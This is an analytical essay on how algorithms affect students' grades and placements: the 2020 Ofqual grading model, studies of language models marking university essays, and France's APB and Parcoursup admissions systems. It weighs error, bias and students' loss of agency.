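|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0% | 3% | 4% | 0.9% | 0 | 1 |
| A | 10% | 14% | 18% | 13.6% | 3 | 4 |
| B | 35% | 38% | 42% | 38.6% | 8 | 10 |
| C | 70% | 67% | 71% | 73.6% | 15 | 17 |
| D | 90% | 88% | 90% | 91.8% | 18 | 20 |
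| E | 100% | 97% | 97% | 100% | 20 | 20 |

The prediction for A* is 0 + 0.9 × (4 − 3) = 0.9%. In a class of 20, that is 0.18 of a student. The model awards the first A* only when the prediction reaches half a student, so Amina gets an A. The national adjustment at the end could raise her to an A* only if it lowered the A* boundary a long way, from 600 to her artificial mark of 587.

The calculation already included her excellent GCSEs. With Ofqual's example figures, a student in the top band adds 0.361 of an A* to what the national pattern predicts for the class. Because that is less than half, one such student could not earn the school its first A* if her classmates resembled earlier years' students. Her A-level work could not earn it either, because it could only improve her rank and she was already first. The ranking did not show how far apart students were, so she would have got the same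 A whether she was far ahead of the second-ranked student or barely ahead.

Other students had more influence over their grades, but could only raise them by lowering a classmate's. The fourth-ranked student's teachers gave him an A, but the model gave him a B. He would have kept the A if he had overtaken the third-ranked student, who would then have dropped to a B. In all, the model lowered eight of the class's 20 grades.

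A school's past results could also help students. At a school where 10% of history students usually got an A*, the top two in a similar class of 20 would get one even if both were weaker than Amina. They would have no reason to complain about the grade, but they would have had no more control over the number of A*s in their class than Amina had in hers.

### What students could still control

Ordinary exam grades also depend partly on statistics. In a normal year, exam boards use students' earlier results to predict how candidates will do nationally, and they take that prediction into account when they set grade boundaries. Each student therefore competes to some extent with every other candidate in the country. But no school has a quota, and an examiner can give Amina's paper a very high mark without knowing where she went to school.

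Cancelling the exams took away students' last chance to do better than expected, and any replacement, including teachers' grades, would have had that effect. France also cancelled exams and relied on marks from the school year (Pénicaud, 2022, *Responsible Use of Algorithms in the Public Sector*). The English model also limited students' grades based on other people's results. Most students' work still affected their grades through the ranking, but for a student in Amina's position, better work made no difference.

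Students also couldn't plan around the rules, because the schoolwork that teachers would use as evidence was largely finished by the time Ofqual settled them. Ofqual consulted the public in April and explained its general approach over the following months, but it published the precise model only on results day. *Can algorithms ever make the grade?* (Jones and Safak, 2020), an analysis for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on data and AI, suggests that Ofqual held back details until schools had submitted their judgements so that teachers wouldn't tailor grades to the model. That would be a sensible reason for delay in June, but not for waiting until August. In July a parliamentary committee urged Ofqual to publish the model. The Royal Statistical Society had also offered the help of independent statisticians, but Ofqual wanted them to sign a five-year non-disclosure agreement.

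Students who disliked their grade could take an exam in the autumn or the following summer. That gave them back the chance to show what they could do, but for many it came too late to start university that year. This was a serious drawback, and it made the exams more useful to students who were able to wait a year.

### Results day, appeals and the reversal

When the results came out on 13 August, 58.7% of the 718,276 A-level grades in England were the same as the teachers' grades. The model had lowered 39.1%, or roughly 281,000 (35.6% by one grade, 3.3% by two and 0.2% by three or more), and raised about 2%. News reports and official documents often presented the 39.1% as a share of students, but Ofqual was counting grades. The average student took 2.6 A levels, so the share of students who had at least one grade lowered was probably higher than 39%.

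A single grade could decide whether an applicant got a place, because English universities make most offers before the exams, on condition that the applicant gets certain grades. If Amina's offer had required an A* and two As, three As would not have met it, and the university could have given her place to someone else. Universities began accepting and rejecting applicants on the calculated grades the day they came out. Jones and Safak argue that this made even a successful appeal inadequate, since a corrected grade could arrive after the place had gone. They think schools should have been able to appeal in the weeks before results day.

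The right to appeal was also narrow. Only schools could appeal, so a student had to persuade hers to do it. The school could argue that it had submitted the wrong information or that the exam board had made a mistake with the data. Shortly before results day, Ofqual also allowed schools to argue that their past students were a poor guide to that year's, which might have helped Amina. But nobody could appeal on the ground that teachers had misjudged a student's grade or rank. A student who suspected an unfair or discriminatory process could complain to the school or exam board, according to *Decision notice* (2021), a later freedom of information ruling by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO).

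The appeal rules kept changing while students were trying to use them. On the day before results, Williamson said that students could appeal for the grade from their mock exam, a practice exam that schools set themselves. Ofqual published the criteria for a valid mock two days after the results and withdrew them that evening. The offer was also unfair to students who hadn't revised for their mock because it didn't count at the time.

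It was hard to find anyone who would take responsibility for a grade. Teachers had ranked pupils but had not decided their results, exam boards had applied Ofqual's method, and Ofqual had followed the minister's direction. Jo-Anne Baird, a member of Ofqual's advisory group cited by Jones and Safak, said that the government had specifically asked for control of grade inflation and that the model was the best available given that requirement. The Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, later told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had nearly derailed their results. Blaming the algorithm in this way is close to what Rubel and colleagues call agency laundering, since the model had done roughly what his government asked for.

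On 16 August hundreds of students protested, some chanting against the algorithm. A petition by the student Curtis Parfitt-Ford gathered more than 250,000 signatures, and the legal group Foxglove threatened court action on his behalf under the slogan "Grade the student, not the school". The government gave way on 17 August and agreed to give students the higher of their teachers' grade and the calculated grade (Ofqual, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020).

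Amina would now have her A*, but the reversal mostly improved students' results rather than their control over them. They still hadn't taken an exam, and a student whose teachers had underrated her had no better way to dispute their judgement than before. A mass protest changed the grades, and a student with an unusual complaint couldn't have organised one. Information about individual schools was also slow to emerge. In August 2021 the ICO ordered Ofqual to release the share of grades that the model had raised or lowered at each school. Ofqual had resisted, partly because the government had assured teachers that it would not publish school-level results for 2020.

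### The case for the model

Ofqual had good reason not to use teachers' grades alone. They would have raised the share of A* grades from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, and the share at B or above from 51.1% to 64.9%. Under Ofqual's model, the shares were 8.9% and 53.8%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how each student would do on a good day. This is a natural way to predict one student's grade, but some students have bad days in a real exam, so such predictions are too high overall.

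A general rise in grades would have mattered less if every school had been equally generous, but Ofqual had no time to train teachers to a common standard, and some schools were more optimistic than others. A student with strict teachers would then lose a university place to someone with more generous ones, and she would have had no control over that either. The model replaced the arbitrary influence of teachers' generosity with that of earlier students' results.

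The interim report also describes how Ofqual tested the model on 2019 students, whose real results it knew. Among schools with at least ten entries, the model was within one grade for more than 90% of students in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. It got the exact grade right for about 60%, according to Jones and Safak. That is broadly comparable to how often an ordinary examiner's marking leads to the grade a senior examiner would have given.

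This comparison has two problems. Ofqual's accuracy figures assume that the schools' rankings were correct, but teachers make mistakes when ranking students, so the model was probably less accurate in 2020 than in the tests. The two kinds of error also leave students in different positions, because someone else can reread a paper that an examiner marked wrongly, whereas Amina had no paper to reread if the model underestimated her.

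Ofqual also tested whether the model treated groups fairly by checking whether its predictions for 2019 were less accurate at schools with more girls, poor pupils, ethnic minority pupils or pupils with special educational needs. The effects were very small and often statistically indistinguishable from zero. One of the largest was in GCSE history, where a school with ten percentage points more white pupils on free school meals could expect the model to overestimate its grade 4 pass rate by 1.6 percentage points, an error in the school's favour. Ofqual's analysis of the 2020 grades found no evidence that the process had introduced bias.

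The small-class rule is harder to defend on these grounds. Independent schools tend to have smaller classes, so more of their students kept their teachers' optimistic grades. The share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at independent schools between 2019 and 2020, but by 2.0 at comprehensives and 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges. Ofqual had expected small classes to do better, but decided that marking larger classes more harshly to hold down the national total would be worse. That seems right, but it meant a student's influence over her grade depended partly on her subject. Students got their teachers' grades outright at 70% of the schools offering German, but at only 8% of those offering psychology.

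None of the group tests addresses Amina's complaint. A model can be fair on average to girls, poor pupils and every other group Ofqual checked, and still have no way to recognise one outstanding student at a school with modest results. Jones and Safak say Ofqual's model was particularly harsh on strong year groups at historically weak schools. Ofqual had considered giving improving schools higher predictions but decided against it because improvement rarely lasts. Only 0.8% of schools had beaten the national change in GCSE results in both 2015 and 2016. Ofqual's decision was statistically reasonable, but a student at a school that did keep improving had no way to prove that before the model set her grade.

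### Whether people or software decided

European data protection law, which still applied in the UK in 2020, restricts solely automated decisions, which are those made without meaningful human involvement. Critics argued that the grades fell under this rule. Ofqual said they didn't, because teachers and exam boards had taken part. Jones and Safak report that Ofqual also said the model profiled schools rather than individuals and that people reviewed the process. The ICO accepted this reading and advised students to take their concerns to the exam boards first.

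Reuben Binns called Ofqual's interpretation absurd. In a post that Jones and Safak quote, he pointed out that the teachers' ranking was an input to the algorithm, which then made the final decision. He added that reviewing a school's results is not the same as reviewing a student's grade.

Binns has the better of the argument, at least for larger classes, because nobody who knew Amina's work could decide to give her an A*. Her teachers tried to, but the model did not use their grade. The exam board staff who ran the calculation had none of her work in front of them, and until an appeal, nobody had the job of considering whether the grade was right for her. Ofqual still has a reasonable case, since the ranking was a human judgement about each student, the model never changed it, and in a class of three the teachers decided the grades entirely. The government reversed course before a court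 could rule on the dispute.

The International Baccalaureate, a diploma that students take in many countries, raised the same problem that summer. Its organisers had also cancelled exams, and they calculated grades partly from schools' past results. Norway's data protection authority treated the grades as profiling of individual students. It notified the organisation that it intended to order corrections, because the grades broke the legal requirements that personal data be accurate and used fairly. The organisation had until 21 August to respond. This approach avoided the argument over human involvement, because those requirements apply whether a person or a program makes the decision.

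## How lost agency differs from error and bias

Ofqual checked how accurate its model was and how it treated different groups, but neither check could have picked up Amina's complaint that nothing she did could earn her an A*. Students who object to a machine's mark may mean that it is wrong, that wrong marks affect some groups more than others, or that they have lost some ability to affect or contest the result. One system can provoke all three complaints, but they require different evidence and remedies. If a student asks for a rereading and the university replies with its software's accuracy figures, it has addressed a complaint about error rather than her request to contest the mark.

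### Three separate complaints

Error and bias both depend on comparing the mark a student received with the mark her work deserved. For one student,

error = mark awarded − mark deserved.

For two groups of students,

bias = average error in one group − average error in the other.

If a marker gives half of the native English speakers and half of the other students five marks too many, and everyone else five too few, every mark is wrong but the bias between the two groups is zero. If the marks are right for native English speakers and three too low for the other students, the bias is three marks.

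An error can occur without bias or loss of agency. A tired examiner might skip a page of a history essay and give it 64 instead of 69, a slip that could affect any student. The student complains, a colleague reads the skipped page, and the mark goes up to 69.

Bias always makes somebody's mark wrong, but not necessarily the mark of the person complaining. Examiners might, for example, give two extra marks to essays in the confident style that private schools teach. A state-school student gets the 69 she deserves, with full reasons and the option of a rereading. A classmate who writes in that style gets 70 for an essay that deserves 68, and wins the scholarship. The state-school student has lost none of her five abilities, and a rereading of her essay would only confirm the 69.

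The language model that matched the professor's marks, with nobody available to reread them, is an example of lost agency without error or bias.

A statistician could calculate error and bias from a spreadsheet of every student's group, actual mark and deserved mark. She could not use it to find out whether anyone would have listened to a complaint, or what mark a student would have got for a different essay. Research on machine marking mostly produces data of this kind, so it provides more evidence about error than about agency.

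### How far the machines' marks were wrong

*Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with human markers on 761 psychology assignments from the University of Cambridge, the University of Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan University. The assignments already had official marks from the universities' normal process. In March 2026 the researchers had each model mark all of them without any marked essays as examples, much as a lecturer with a chatbot might.

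The researchers first tried 27 versions of the instructions on a fifth of the assignments. The versions differed in how much of the marking criteria they contained, whether they included the usual distribution of marks, and how the model was meant to arrive at a mark. For each model, the researchers picked the version that produced marks closest to the human ones and tested it on the remaining 608 assignments.

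Their main measure of agreement was quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which gives large disagreements much more weight than small ones and allows for agreement by chance:

QWK = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (K − 1)²

The K different marks run from lowest to highest. Oᵢⱼ is the number of assignments to which the person gave the i-th mark and the machine the j-th. Eᵢⱼ is the number expected if the machine's marks were shuffled at random among the assignments. The penalty w grows with the square of the gap between the two marks. A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than shuffling.

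For example, suppose a person marks four essays at 62, 65, 65 and 68, and no other marks are possible. A machine that gives all four a 65 is exactly right on two and three marks out on the others. But its QWK is 0, because shuffling four identical marks changes nothing. If it gave the first essay 62 instead, the total penalty would be 0.25, against 0.75 expected from shuffling, and the QWK would be 1 − 0.25/0.75 = 0.67. QWK is therefore low for a machine that looks accurate only because it gives every essay a middle mark.

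Corsi and colleagues also averaged the three models' marks, giving more weight to models that had been more accurate at that university. The averaged marks agreed with the human ones as follows:

| University | Assignments tested | QWK | Same degree class | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 106 | 0.61 | 63% | 5.2 marks |
| Nottingham | 138 | 0.42 | 53% | 5.2 marks |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 364 | 0.34 | 35% | 8.3 marks |

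No single model was best everywhere. GPT-5.4 had the highest QWK of the three at Cambridge and the lowest at the other two universities.

Human markers also disagree about essays, so the models' results need a human benchmark. Corsi and colleagues had only one official mark for each assignment, so they couldn't measure how far two people would have differed on the same work. Instead, they used earlier research on British psychology degrees, where the correlation between first and second markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 on compulsory courses. The highest rank correlation between any single model and the human marks, which measures how similarly the two order the essays, was within that range at Cambridge (0.67) and just below it at Nottingham (0.46) and Manchester Metropolitan (0.43).

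The paper's figures don't support an explanation given in the University of Cambridge's article *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*. The article says the researchers suspect that the range of grades explains the difference between universities, because it was narrowest at Cambridge. However, Nottingham's marks had the narrowest spread, and the mix of grades accounted for only about an eighth of the gap in accuracy between Cambridge and Manchester Metropolitan. The rest came from less accurate marking of work in the same degree class. The assignments or the students' writing may have been harder for the models to judge, or the human marks may have been less consistent, in which case some of the error attributed to the models came from the human markers.

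The clearest pattern was that all three models pulled marks towards the low sixties. On average, they gave 11.6 marks too many to work that people had marked below 50 and 11.9 too few to First-class work, enough to turn a 75 into an upper second. For work that people had marked between 60 and 64, the average difference was less than two marks.

A second human marker would also produce some compression. Some essays get very high marks because the first marker was generous, and a second marker will tend to give those lower marks. If two human markers' scores have a correlation of 0.6 and the same spread, essays ten marks apart in one marker's scores will be about six apart, on average, in the other's. The models' marks for such essays differ by only about three, so unreliable human marking is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

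Attempts to correct the models' marking mostly failed. Warning the models that they tended to compress marks improved none of them and made Claude less accurate. Adding 3.9 to every mark Claude gave reduced its average error from 7.4 marks to 6.7. But stretching Claude's marks to match the spread of the human marks raised the average error to 7.6, because it enlarged the mistakes along with the real differences between essays.

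Two other studies from 2026 show why a good average is weak evidence that students are getting the right marks. In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant mark 50 first-year bioscience essays in several ways. The human average was 66.1, and the machine averages ranged from 3.6 marks below it to 7.3 above. On individual essays, the machine marks ranged from 24 below the human mark to 21 above. The models also compressed the range of marks, typically giving about 16 marks more to an essay that a person had given 50, and about 13 fewer to one that had got 80. Giving the models human marks and feedback as examples improved the results only modestly and inconsistently. The pattern matches that of the psychology study, although each essay had a single human marker and both models are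 older than those in that study.

Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, explain the problem with a simple case. If five essays deserve 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20, a marker who gives those marks in reverse order gets the average and the spread exactly right but puts every essay except the middle one in the wrong place. Something somewhat similar happened with 275 physics essays, grouped into 55 scripts of five. When the researchers showed the models examples of marked work, the average machine mark moved close to the human one, but the machines' ranking of the scripts was almost unrelated to the human ranking. The models did far better on structured physics questions, so essays seem to be particularly hard for them to mark. Human markers' rankings of essays can also be unreliable, which limits what any such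 comparison can prove.

### Whether the errors fall unequally

None of this establishes bias in the sense used here, because Corsi and colleagues didn't compare errors by students' sex, ethnicity or first language. They did find that accuracy differed between universities. On average the combined machine marks were 2.7 marks too low at Manchester Metropolitan and 2.5 too low at Cambridge, so neither university's students were much worse off overall. But the errors at Manchester Metropolitan were larger in both directions, and First-class work there lost 13.8 marks on average. If an employer or a master's course compared graduates of the two universities by machine marks, the best Manchester Metropolitan students would have good reason to complain.

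Language may be another source of bias. The researchers measured 33 features of each assignment, such as length, range of vocabulary and sentence complexity. Human marks were reliably correlated with five of them, and the combined machine marks with 20. A statistical model that used these features and the student's university accounted for 11% of the variation in human marks but 38% in the combined machine marks. Averaging the marks of several grading models removes some random variation and so exaggerates the contrast, but the figure for each grading model alone was still between 32% and 37%.

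Language mattered to human markers too. Both people and machines gave higher marks to longer, more informative assignments, and all three universities' criteria include style and presentation. The clearest difference was that complex sentences were associated with higher machine marks but had no detectable relationship with human marks.

If students who write in a second language use simpler sentences, a machine that favours complex ones could give them lower marks for work of the same quality. Corsi and colleagues raise this concern about fairness, noting that such features vary with language background and schooling. Their study gives a reason to look for bias but doesn't show that it exists. To find out, someone would have to compare essays of equal quality by students from different backgrounds.

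### What the same findings mean for students' control

Compression affects agency as well as accuracy, because improving the work raises the mark by less. A student who spends an extra fortnight turning a 60 into a 70 by human standards might gain only three marks from the machine. The evidence for this is indirect, since the researchers compared different students' assignments rather than successive drafts of one. If the pattern holds for drafts too, students can still affect their marks, but much less than they could with a human marker.

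In the tests of the instructions, Claude and Gemini marked most accurately with no criteria at all, and GPT-5.4 did best with a short description of each class. The university's full criteria made Gemini's marks worse by 1.3 on average and helped neither of the others. A university that cared only about accuracy might therefore choose a marker that had never received the full criteria. Its marks might be closer to the professors', but students who plan their work around the published criteria would have less reason to think that following them would improve their marks.

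Students also can't control how staff use the software. In Kay and colleagues' study, GPT-5.1 Instant's marks averaged 3.6 below the human markers' when it received only the rubric and an essay, and 7.3 above them when it marked the essays one after another in a single chat. The two methods differed by almost 11 marks on average, with the same essays and the same rubric. A student would have no way of knowing which method her lecturer had used.

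If a student objects to her mark, running the program again is unlikely to help. When Corsi and colleagues had models mark 165 assignments five times, the marks hardly changed. This consistency is useful in a marker, but it means a second run gives almost no evidence about whether the first mark was right.

Checking a grade with a different company's model is less useful than it sounds. All three models erred in the same direction on 63.4% of the assignments, compared with an expected 18.8% if their errors had been independent, so averaging them did no better than using the best single model. A department that rejected a complaint because two more models agreed with the first would be relying on models that tend to make the same mistakes.

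The models may also sometimes have agreed because the human marker was wrong. If a lecturer gave a weak essay 75, three accurate models would all appear to have marked it too low. The study has only one human mark for each assignment, so it can't show whether the marker or the models were wrong. Another person could reread the essay, but they may defer to the model's mark if they have seen it.

The study measured marks, so it could not show how students feel about them. OPRAISE's *AI in University Assessment*, a report from the same project, adds nine focus groups with 14 staff and 11 students. Some of the students said they would feel "cheated" if AI marked their work. One from Manchester Metropolitan worried about working hard on an essay and then finding it had not "been received by anyone of importance". Participants described a "social contract" in which students make an effort and staff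 pay attention to what they produce. The University of Cambridge's article quotes a researcher as saying that "many students" would feel cheated, which is a strong claim to base on 11 students.

Better marks would not necessarily remove this feeling. Participants struggled to tell human feedback from AI feedback of the same length, so the wording of the feedback can't have been the whole problem. Some agreed, though, that they might have more confidence in "a specialised marking tool" than in "AI marking". This suggests that part of the objection is to the name, and that part might fade as people get used to the software.

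### If the machine were accurate and unbiased

If a machine always gave the deserved mark, it would end complaints about error and bias. A student could then affect her mark through her work, but she could still lack the other four abilities.

These abilities would still matter if the marks were perfect. A student has no way of checking that her own mark is right, and a university that stopped hearing complaints would lose one of its ways of noticing when the machine went wrong. People also argue about the standard itself. A student who writes her history essay as a dialogue and gets 58 may accept that most historians would give it 58, and still argue that the department should value that kind of work more. No measurement could settle that disagreement, so she needs to be able to discuss it with someone who has authority over the standard.

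The legal scholar Aziz Huq argues against a general right to have a person decide. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he considers four possible grounds for one: that people are more accurate, that the individual should be able to take part and give reasons, that the state owes each person individual attention and a reasoned judgement, and that machine decisions have harmful wider effects, such as shifting power in society. He concludes that none justifies the right in general.

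Huq argues that human and machine decisions are less different than they seem. People design the software, choose its data and adjust it, so every machine decision already has some human input. A right to a human decision is therefore meaningful only if it requires human judgement after the machine has classified the particular person. Defenders of the right then have to explain why the timing matters. Huq argues that they can't do so by pointing to the difficulty of understanding machines, because we can't observe other people's thinking either.

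His alternative is a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision", which would include due process, privacy and equality. In *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, an essay in the online magazine Psyche, he explains how this right might work. Auditors or an ombudsman would ask how often a system errs and who is harmed by its errors. They would also ask whether its designers can justify their choices given the best technology available, and if the designers can't, the remedy would be a better machine.

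He prefers audits partly because individual appeals can make results less fair. With the 2020 grades in mind, he argues that richer families are more likely to appeal and may sometimes win higher grades than their children deserve. Results can become less fair even when every successful appeal is justified. Suppose a model wrongly lowers 100 grades at a private school and 100 at a comprehensive of the same size. Sixty students at the private school and ten at the comprehensive appeal, and all of them win. The number of wrong grades falls from 200 to 130, but 90 of those are at the comprehensive and only 40 at the private school. The appeals reduced error, but they created a bias against the comprehensive and gave more control to the students who knew how to use them.

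Huq also argues that human review of an algorithm tends to add mistakes, though one of his own examples is evidence against this. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's MiDAS software flagged 40,195 unemployment claims as fraudulent, and about 85% of the flags were false. When people worked with the system, about 44% were false. Huq rightly says that 44% is still dreadful, but flagged claimants would have been much better off with a person involved, at least until somebody replaced the software.

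His argument has limits that matter for marking. It concerns decisions by the state, and he would not use machines for morally charged judgements or where there is nothing suitable to predict. A college that forecasts whether a student will pass mathematics can later check its forecasts against the results of those it admits. With an essay, the closest thing to a prediction target is the mark a person would give. A university therefore needs human markers to check whether its machine is well calibrated, and it needs them again whenever the criteria or the model changes.

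A student can also have a reasonable complaint when the forecasts are well calibrated. If the college's forecasts are calibrated, 57 of every 100 students with a forecast of 57% would pass college-level mathematics. With a threshold of 60%, all 100 go into the remedial course. An audit of the forecasts would find nothing wrong, even though most of these students didn't need the course. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) argues that whether a rule respects the right to be an exception depends on how far the rule is tailored to individuals, how uncertain its result is and how much harm a mistake would do. On that view, a student whose forecast is 57% has a stronger claim to a closer look than one whose forecast is 5%, and a stronger claim still if the remedial course would delay her degree.

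None of this shows that a person has to do the looking. Some people think being judged by a person matters in itself. Solove and Matsumi (2024) come close to this view when they argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations which algorithms are not ready to make and may never be. They also warn that automation favours whatever can be quantified, and so changes the nature of the decision. These are mostly reasons to expect worse decisions from machines, however, and a good enough machine could in principle answer them. (They also accept that people often do badly at reviewing an algorithm's output.)

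The students who would feel cheated have a different reason. They wrote for a reader, and a perfect mark from a program would not give them one. An essay is partly an attempt to persuade somebody, so it seems natural to be disappointed if nobody reads it. This is closer to a complaint about a broken promise than to a loss of agency, since being read doesn't by itself let a student do anything. The strength of the complaint depends on what the university led the student to expect. A dissertation student who has discussed her project with a supervisor for a year can expect the supervisor to read it. A candidate in an anonymous exam, whose tired examiner marks 400 scripts in a week, was never going to get much recognition, and may reasonably care more about an accurate mark and a chance to challenge it.

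I find Huq persuasive that universities don't owe every student a human marker.

His case against letting students ask for one is weaker, because an audit covers the whole system and can't address whether this essay deserved more than 69.

### When many universities share one model

A rejected applicant can usually apply elsewhere, which helps more if other universities judge differently. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) argue that the spread of a single algorithm can remove this option. They write about hiring and lending, but their argument also applies to admissions.

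They begin by claiming that an isolated arbitrary decision usually doesn't wrong anyone. They mainly use "arbitrary" to mean that a decision doesn't serve the decision-maker's own aims. An employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish, but they think an applicant with black ones generally has no right to a more sensible employer. They allow exceptions where other rights are involved, and suggest that one might arise when people have relied on announced criteria. That exception could cover much of university marking, because a student who has spent a term working to a published rubric has a stronger claim to be marked by it than the job applicant has to a sensible interview policy.

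A rule of hiring only people with purple shoelaces becomes a serious problem if every employer adopts it, because people with black laces then can't get a job anywhere. Creel and Hellman argue that the same thing happens when one algorithm, or several built on the same data, makes decisions across a whole sector. Every system misjudges some people, and they are the same people each time when the system is shared.

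Suppose an applicant is good enough for five universities, and each has a 1 in 5 chance of wrongly rejecting her. If they make their mistakes independently, the chance that all five reject her is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If they all use the same model and threshold, it is 1 in 5. Each university's error rate is the same in both cases, and could also be the same for every social group, so testing any one university for error and bias would not reveal the difference. When the universities share a model, the applicant loses the ability to get a different judgement by applying elsewhere.

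Human decisions aren't fully independent, because admissions tutors see the same grades and reference, so the true contrast is smaller than this calculation suggests. But buying software from different companies might not restore much independence. The three models in the psychology study came from competing companies and still tended to err in the same direction.

One of Creel and Hellman's proposals for breaking up the uniformity is to build some randomness into the algorithms. For admissions, this would resemble a lottery among applicants near the threshold, giving someone the model undervalued a chance at one university or another. Randomness would make little sense for marks, because a student whose essay deserves a First should get one, and a random adjustment would give her another reason to complain.

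### How complaints bring errors and bias to light

Lost agency, error and bias are separate complaints, but a student who can contest her result may also expose error or bias. Huq retells the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her by mistake. The error came to light only because one official chose to investigate. Creel and Hellman make a similar point about explanations. If a lender tells a woman that it refused her a loan because of an earlier bankruptcy, and she has never been bankrupt, she can correct the record.

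Several complaints together can point to a bias that no single student could detect. A student who thinks the machine marked her down for her plain style has only her own essay as evidence. If a department upholds a dozen complaints in a year and notices that most came from students writing in a second language, it has a reason to check the whole class's grades. The pattern wouldn't prove bias, because those students might have complained more often, but without the complaints the department might not have looked.

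However, students are more likely to complain about marks that are too low than about marks that are too high. If a machine compresses marks, a student whose First-class essay gets 63 may well object, but one whose failing essay gets 50 will probably keep quiet. The department might then conclude that the machine is harsh. If it added a few marks to everyone's score, the overmarked essays would move even further from the marks they deserved.

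To see both halves of the problem, the department would need people to re-mark a random sample of essays, including ones nobody had complained about, without seeing the machine's marks. Huq recommends this sort of audit, which would also pick up errors affecting students who don't know how to appeal or are afraid to. But a sample of 50 essays from a class of 400 leaves out 350 students, and any of them who thinks her mark is wrong still needs someone to ask.

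## Placement algorithms and the choices they leave students

A mark limits a student's options only when somebody uses it to make a decision. Placement software makes all or much of that decision by assigning her to a university or course. Her remaining choices depend on the rules that people built into the software, such as who gets priority when places run short and whether she can wait for a better offer. France replaced its national placement rules in 2018 and plans to replace them again in 2028, which makes it possible to compare how different rules affect similar applicants.

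### Admission Post-Bac and its lottery

In France, anyone who passes the baccalauréat, the exam at the end of secondary school, may go to university. Most ordinary degree programmes at public universities are therefore non-selective. Until 2018, this meant they couldn't reject applicants for weak grades, though they could run out of places. Selective programmes, such as the preparatory classes for elite schools, choose their students.

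In France, applicants to both selective and non-selective programmes used a platform called Admission Post-Bac (APB), which dated from 2003 and covered the whole country from 2009, as AFP reported in *Etudes supérieures* (2017). The French data protection authority, the CNIL, described how APB worked in *Décision n°2017-053 du 30 août 2017* (2017). Applicants listed up to 24 programmes in order of preference. Selective programmes could rank applicants with a module that took account of grades, CVs or interviews. For non-selective programmes, an algorithm ranked applicants by their home region, the position they had given the programme on their list, and their family situation. If too many applicants tied, the algorithm gave each a random number.

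A second algorithm then made offers in three rounds, giving each applicant at most one per round. An applicant could accept an offer for good, hold it in the hope of something higher on her list, or refuse it.

The lottery drew most of the anger, but the rule about list position also limited what applicants could safely ask for. Suppose Chloé wants to study psychology at her local university but would settle for law. Psychology has room for a third of the local applicants who put it first. Law has 100 places, and 120 other local applicants have put it first. If Chloé puts psychology first and loses the draw, she ranks behind all 120 of them and misses out on law too. If she puts law first, she has an 83% chance of a place there (100 ÷ 121). An applicant who didn't understand the rule and simply listed what she wanted would risk losing both without having chosen to.

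Nearly 170 programmes used the lottery, according to a parliamentary question published by France's National Assembly. Better schoolwork couldn't improve an applicant's chances in the draw.

After a complaint in November 2016, the CNIL inspected the institute in Toulouse that ran APB. It found that universities had no control over the final ranking for non-selective programmes, and that an applicant whom the algorithm ranked too low couldn't get in any other way. When applicants objected, the ministry replied that the programme had too many applicants and that it had applied the legal criteria, without mentioning an algorithm. Nobody reconsidered the applicants' cases in light of their objections. A French law of 1978 prohibited basing decisions with legal effects solely on automated profiling. The CNIL gave the ministry three months to stop making such decisions, to have people take applicants'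 comments into account, and to explain the system's logic to those who asked.

The CNIL didn't order an end to the lottery itself. Human review could have done little for an applicant with a bad lottery number, but it could have helped someone who needed to live near a sick parent in another region, a need the three criteria didn't cover.

### How Parcoursup divides the work

The ministry replaced APB with Parcoursup in 2018. Applicants no longer rank their wishes when they apply. The national platform collects the applications and sends out offers, while each programme examines and ranks its own applicants. At a non-selective programme with too few places, a committee of teaching staff sets criteria within the institution's general ones, examines the files and makes proposals to the head of the institution, who decides.

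Committees may use their own software to help rank applicants, since reading 3,000 applications at ten minutes each would take 500 hours. A committee might have a program rank every applicant by a weighted average of school marks, and then read the files of applicants near the likely cut-off. Whoever chooses the weights would then determine most of the ranking before anyone opens a file.

The platform follows the committees' lists but also applies quotas, including some for pupils on scholarships. The ministries estimate that without the scholarship quotas, nearly 19,400 of these pupils would probably not have had an offer from the programme they joined in 2026, according to Clubic's *Beaucoup pestent contre Parcoursup dans la rue* (2026). Geographical rules can widen options too. The ministry treated the whole Paris region as one zone, so pupils from Créteil, the education region east of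 the capital, counted as local applicants in Paris. In a reply published by the Assemblée nationale, it said that 6.7% more of them then received offers in Paris and 11.6% more accepted one.

Parcoursup gave applicants more influence through their schoolwork than the lottery did, because grades now count even at non-selective programmes. Since the number of places was fixed, this improved the chances of pupils with strong grades at the expense of those with weak grades, who had had an equal chance under the lottery.

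The responses an applicant can receive also depend on the type of programme. According to digiSchool's guide for applicants, *Résultats Parcoursup 2026* (2026), only selective programmes can reject an applicant. Non-selective programmes can accept applicants, put them on the waiting list, or offer a "yes, if", which commits them to catch-up classes, tutoring or a longer degree. An applicant who is 2,000 places down a waiting list that moves by 300 is in effect rejected, but may wait all summer to find out.

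### What committees may keep secret

UNEF, a students' union, wanted to see the local tools used by admissions committees. French public bodies generally have to disclose the rules of the algorithms they use for decisions about individuals, but the law that created Parcoursup made an exception for these committees. Only applicants could ask for the criteria and academic reasons behind a decision, and only about their own applications after the committee had decided. UNEF argued that the exception violated the constitutional right of access to administrative documents and made it harder to challenge a refusal in court.

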